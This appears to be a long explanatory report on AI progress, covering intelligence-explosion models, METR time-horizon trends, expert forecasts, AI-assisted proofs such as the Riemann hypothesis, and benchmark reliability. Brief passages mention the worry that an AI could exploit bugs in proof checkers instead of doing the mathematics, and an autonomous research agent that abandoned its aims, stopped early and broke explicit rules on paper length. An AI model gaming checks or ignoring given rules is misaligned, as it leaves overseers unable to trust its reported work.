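Growth accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought imagines an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers, and each later doubling doubles the number again. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before.

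Economists measure this balance by the returns to research effort, which is how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. Returns above 1 produce acceleration, as an exponent above 1 does in Ord's equation.

Forethought's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its figures for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Only one of their three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1. They consider the data so weak that they call for experiments to replace it.

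Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They used

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than now, and what now takes a year would take five weeks.

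The estimated λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, but Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Computing power grew along with the workforce in the years the data cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, the exponent would be 0.99, and the runaway growth would disappear. Other errors push the opposite way. For example, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after pre-training.

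### Slow experiments

All these models treat research mainly as thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments and train models. If that work takes half the time and nobody can speed it up, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, thinking is a good substitute. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, it is hardly a substitute at all, and progress depends on getting more chips. They had little data on what companies spend on research, so it remains unclear which model is right.

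Supporters of the explosion argument reply that researchers can often predict how a large system will behave from small experiments, and that AI might get better at such predictions. Computing power is also growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar and spending on them grows about 2.5 times. But new chips depend on factories, which can't expand as quickly as software can improve.

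Tasks that AI cannot do are another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks in which doing more of one doesn't easily make up for doing less of another. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A million extra copies of an AI would help little if they all had to wait for a person to do a task that none of them could.

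Even full automation would not guarantee an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full automation from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. If returns were low enough, machines could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

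Ord adds that the time each cycle of improvement takes also limits growth, whatever the returns. Someone has to design and train a new system before it can help with the next one, and training a leading model can take three months or more. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, so ability can't become infinite in that time, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines replaced people in the cycle, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off.

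An intelligence explosion might level off at different points for different abilities. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help much where no computer can check the answers, so an explosion could make machines far better than people at mathematics and programming but still worse at open-ended work.

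## Forecasts of when AI will surpass people

Ord's equation can describe growth that speeds up or levels off, but it doesn't give a date. The three main ways to forecast one are to extend a measured trend, survey people who follow the field, or model how AI research leads to better AI. Extending a trend works only if the trend continues and measures the right thing. A survey's accuracy depends on the respondents' judgement and the wording of the questions. Modelling makes the assumptions explicit, but requires estimates of quantities that nobody has measured well.

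### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian estimate GPT-4's 50% horizon at four minutes.

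METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task, but that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

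Each AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because when t equals h the right side is zero and p is one half.

An AI with a two-hour 50% horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually works several times faster than they do. Its success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so they resemble a freelancer on the first day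 more than an employee who knows the project.

### Extending the trend

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of 196.5 days over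 the whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023.

If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, would require a 50-fold increase, or about 5.64 doublings (2<sup>5.64</sup> ≈ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until July 2028.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, but the fitted curve can be used to estimate horizons at higher rates. In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, about an eighth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, so if that ratio still holds, each quadrupling of the odds requires tasks an eighth as long. A 99% success rate, or odds of 99:1, takes about 3.3 quadruplings, which means tasks about a thousand times shorter. The system with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about two and a half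 minutes at 99%, and would need about ten more doublings to reach 40 hours at that rate.

| Success rate required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 130.8 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2028 | November 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% | June 2029 | December 2029 | July 2031 |
| 99% | July 2031 | June 2032 | April 2035 |

The bottom row is the least reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, as the table assumes. If so, requiring higher reliability makes the forecast date later but doesn't slow the trend.

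These dates are not forecasts of AGI. A system that could do a year-long software project might still be poor at other work, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. These differences matter less if every field improves at the same pace. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's would need ten doublings to reach software's current level, or about three years at the fastest rate. METR did find similar exponential trends in other fields, but mostly on tasks that also had clear answers.

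### Disputes over the measure

Most real work is messier than METR's tasks. Success can be hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November update therefore included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. It adds that Claude Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

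Internal company data also suggest shorter horizons. In OpenAI's own measurements, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, not a week, on the work its researchers assign. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons estimated in METR's terms are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's in-house horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

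This is the strongest evidence against reading METR's trend as a forecast about jobs. It has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. He had to infer METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has published less detailed data. Employees may also assign some impossible tasks, and if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no system could reach 80% success. AI could still surpass people on the slower in-house trend, but it would take longer.

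Measurements of how long people take on tasks are another weak point, though they affect the dates less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, which would move a date by about four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

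A more basic problem is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling depend partly on the choice of measure. Most surveys avoid this problem by asking people to predict a specific event instead of a level of capability.

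### What experts and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The respondents included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

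- It can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065, assuming it happened before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

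Some forecasts give a date for AGI on the condition that it arrives this century, and news reports tend to leave that condition out, which changes the meaning. If the probability of AGI this century is 80% and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also a ban, a war, a system that costs too much to run, or a panel that can't agree on whether AGI has been reached.

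The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report after readers pointed out an error involving questions about what a panel will say, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist could be confident that AGI will exist by 2045 and still doubt that most colleagues will admit it. A footnote in the 2026 report also describes the milestone differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

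The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the nearly identical-sounding question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in their survey a year before.

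Experts and superforecasters have continued to raise their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, where AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

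Leaders of AI companies expect more from AI, and sooner, than most experts do. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI by about 2030, two decades before the median expert's date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the institute's panel, that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know more about unreleased models, but they also have money and careers invested in them, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to run such companies.

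### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass human researchers decades before the median surveyed expert expects AGI. The dates differ partly because the project's forecasts concern AI research, while the survey's definition of AGI covers every desk job. The project also expects automated research to speed up everything else, and many of the surveyed experts evidently don't.

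*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a story built from extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, yet think AGI more likely than not to come after 2029.

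The project then built a mathematical model to go with the story. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers choose the METR horizon that this AI would need, translate it into "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, and estimate when companies will have that much. The model includes AI speeding up the research that makes software more efficient along the way.

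Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether each doubling will need less effective compute than the one before, and the answer can change the date enormously. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the forecasts depend on judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

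In August 2026 the project added two other ways of setting the requirement, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers at those companies work with AI. The modellers prefer uplift. They subtract one from it, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and extrapolate the result. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months.

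The largest revision came in November, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, all the project's forecasters expected this in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

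This forecast depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share were the same at both ends, its contribution could be anything from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way. A speed-up measured in October leads to a superhuman researcher in 2027 only if it keeps growing, which depends on the returns to research.

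The structure of the model matters as well. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Naam objects that the whole approach starts from benchmark performance. By his calculation, the 80% horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work.

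Agreement between the kinds of forecast is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on some of the same evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Survey respondents have seen the same graph, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks them to predict it. If METR's tasks give a misleading picture of progress, all three kinds of forecast could be wrong.

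### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute singled out this question from the tournament's 172 because the result was so surprising, but both groups had been very confident that it would not happen.

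Forecasts of METR's own measure have also been too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative, and by November the horizon was around 40 hours. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

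Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding fairly persuasive reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, possibly including an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

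The AI Futures Project has graded predictions from its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, with no other changes, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The exercise is unusually honest, though the project chose which predictions to grade and how to combine them. The choice of measure also matters a lot, since by November the project judged that AI's effect on research speed was ahead of the scenario.

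Companies' targets are harder to score. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on time and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set the target, defined it and measured the result itself. People at the company still choose the research priorities.

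### Forecasts and proofs of impossibility

A forecast can't refute a proof of impossibility, because the forecaster assumes that the event can happen. Engineers made steam engines more efficient for two centuries, and anyone who extended that trend far enough would have predicted an engine that turns more than 100% of its heat into work, which thermodynamics rules out. If someone found a sound proof that no machine can have general intelligence, METR's trend would have to stop short of it, and the experts' median forecast of 2050 would be wrong. Anyone who rejects a claimed proof has to find the faulty step, as Putnam did with Lucas's argument, or build a machine that has general intelligence.

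Claims about what AI can do in practice, such as those of Landgrebe and Smith and of van Rooij and colleagues, are more vulnerable to evidence from AI's progress, because both imply that progress will stall somewhere. Each time AI gets past a point where a critic expected it to stall, the critic's claim becomes less plausible, and forecasters who predicted the advance beforehand gain some credibility about the next one. A forecast whose date has not yet arrived adds little to the evidence behind it.

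The evidence is weakest for conversation and other open-ended activities, where Landgrebe and Smith most expect AI to fail. We can't infer much about these activities from a steady trend on software tasks that a program can score. METR's newer tasks, such as designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, are closer to them, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

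## What AI has achieved, and whether it shows general intelligence

AI's completed work is stronger evidence than any forecast, and its most impressive results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The problem had been open since 1859. A month earlier AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. No human expert had solved any of these problems. But general intelligence also requires breadth, and AI's record is more mixed on broad tests and on work that can't be checked automatically.

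### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every x from 2 to n therefore gives a good estimate of π(n), the number of primes up to n. In the version that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, considers easiest to understand, the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of n:

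$$\left|\,\pi(n) - \sum_{x=2}^{n} \frac{1}{\ln x}\,\right| \lesssim \sqrt{n}$$

The symbol ≲ means that the formula ignores factors that grow much more slowly than √n. For example, when n is one million, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the true number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000. Checking more cases can never prove the claim for every n. Mathematicians usually work with an equivalent statement, that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single "critical line".

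AI had already proved a weaker result earlier in the autumn, covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and human experts have since worked through it. It shows that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the critical line, so the estimate of the number of primes up to n could be off by about n<sup>7/8</sup>. For n = 10²⁴, that is around 10²¹, or a twentieth of the primes up to n. The full hypothesis reduces the possible error to around 10¹².

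### What Claude did and what Alpöge did

In the summer of 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it produced only an improvement to a related result. An expert, Levent Alpöge, directed the later, successful attempt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge says he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and found the right full-scale setting in which to try them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

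One of Claude's contributions builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To count some set of points, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of them many times over, in the way that x³ is zero three times at x = 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

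$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

so more repetition gives a tighter limit on the number of points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same sense. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, which means a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

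Outsiders can check the proof but not Alpöge's account of how it was found, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Still, he describes both his own and Claude's contributions as essential. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Claude's earlier failure supports this, though the model may have improved in between.

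AI does not always need such help. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the company's 3-SAT algorithm without any human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The paper's web page lists how much of the work people understand as "some parts". OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

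VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the rows of a two-by-two grid are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when written out in full. A shortcut taught in any linear algebra course finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody knew a comparable one for the permanent. The new proofs show that none exists, at least among methods built from additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that both companies' proofs come with versions for Lean, the proof-checking language. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result the year's most important in his field, "for now".

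### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge published no readable paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Within a day, volunteers had run the four checks described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

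- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one with a similar name.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

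It was reasonable to worry about a flaw in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers that year, and that people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He has not yet seen one do so without being asked. He also wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Aaronson reports that over the past year mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had one.

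Lean certifies only the Lean code, which may differ from the written argument published with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying written argument. The Riemann proof has no written argument, so this problem does not arise.

It will take people much longer to understand the proof than it took to check it. On the day of its release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. Marcus complains that the proof has so far yielded no new technique and takes up 250,000 pages. That page count was a joke by Alpöge, who later put the true length at about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports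 in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The chain of theta lifts at least looks like a new technique, although number theorists will need time to judge it. The proof's ugliness hardly matters to whether machines can out-think people, though it matters more to whether mathematicians can use the proof.

### Scores on broad tests

A machine could excel at mathematics and still be useless in other fields. Scores have also risen steeply on two much broader benchmarks.

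Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic disciplines, with short answers that a program can mark. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. The newer model could use tools and the older ones could not, so tools account for part of the gain. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent testing by Artificial Analysis.

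Exams test knowledge and reasoning, but they don't directly test whether an AI can do paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People then judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's November announcement reports a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

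This is the best evidence that AI's progress extends beyond tasks a computer can grade automatically. But Fable 5.2 did worse than the freelancer on nearly six in ten projects, so it is still well short of general intelligence at a professional standard. However, the index compares it with a whole market of specialists. No single freelancer could do all of these projects, and a typical person with no training in architecture or animation would probably score close to zero.

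### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that scores like these measure ability at all. They rely heavily on the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real faults in open-source software and the repairs are checked with the software's own tests. Top systems were scoring near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that these had leaked into their training data.

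Leaked answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject working solutions lower it. The audited problems were also not a random sample, because a model is especially likely to fail where the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the 82 flawed ones make up about 16%. If none of those could be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above what the leading models had reached. OpenAI was right to drop the benchmark, since small differences near the top of the scale no longer meant much. But the audit does not show that the models couldn't repair software.

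Landgrebe and Smith largely accept this. They write that a broken test doesn't prove that models lack the ability it was supposed to measure, and that models also improve, more modestly, on tests that resist leaks. They compare model scores of 70% or more on SWE-bench Verified with leading models' scores of roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses unpublished code, but warn that the newer test is also harder.

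Test questions do leak into training data. The Yale Review describes how GPT-4 did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Models can also be right for the wrong reasons. In a 2018 case, a neural network that seemed to recognise skin cancer had partly learned to look for rulers, which doctors tend to place beside growths that worry them. And a benchmark loses value once companies train for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, and published only the best result.

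Leaked answers cannot explain the solution of an open problem, because an answer can leak only if somebody already has it, and nobody had a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had privately circulated a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach and far from ready. Within hours of its publication, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

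The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case. It was a claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomials. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to show that it is false, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Mathematicians had generally expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that only repeated what it had read would have given the wrong answer.

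A fair objection to many of the earlier results was that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so AI might be solving only those of the thousands of open problems that happen to suit it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for decades as the problem to watch. Williams adds that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

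### Failing at easy questions

A model can also have a high average score and still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they got credit only for being right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

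Random errors are enough to produce a drop this large, because they accumulate over repeated tries as they do over the steps of a long Tower of Hanoi solution. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. If the model had failed the same 3% of questions every time, its score would have stayed at 97%. So at least some of the errors vary between tries, which makes them harder for a user to anticipate than consistent ones. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

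The questions came from a pool of known failures, so the results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. People also get easy questions wrong, but few who could contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have trouble reading a simple diagram. A person's skill at one task is a fairly good guide to their skill at similar tasks. Anyone who judges AI the same way will sometimes trust it too much and sometimes too little.

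### Two rejected research papers

The most informative test of open-ended work is the CRUX study, published in August as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It avoids a weakness of earlier experiments, in which developers submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. Conference decisions on borderline papers are close to random. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that is accepted.

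Kirgis and colleagues therefore found two human-written papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers online. They gave the agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

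The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in trial runs. It did all the engineering without human help, but its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It started from hypotheses similar to the human researchers', then dismissed them based on tiny datasets it had invented or picked by hand. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. It spent less than half its budget, stopped with hours left, and broke explicit rules about the papers' length.

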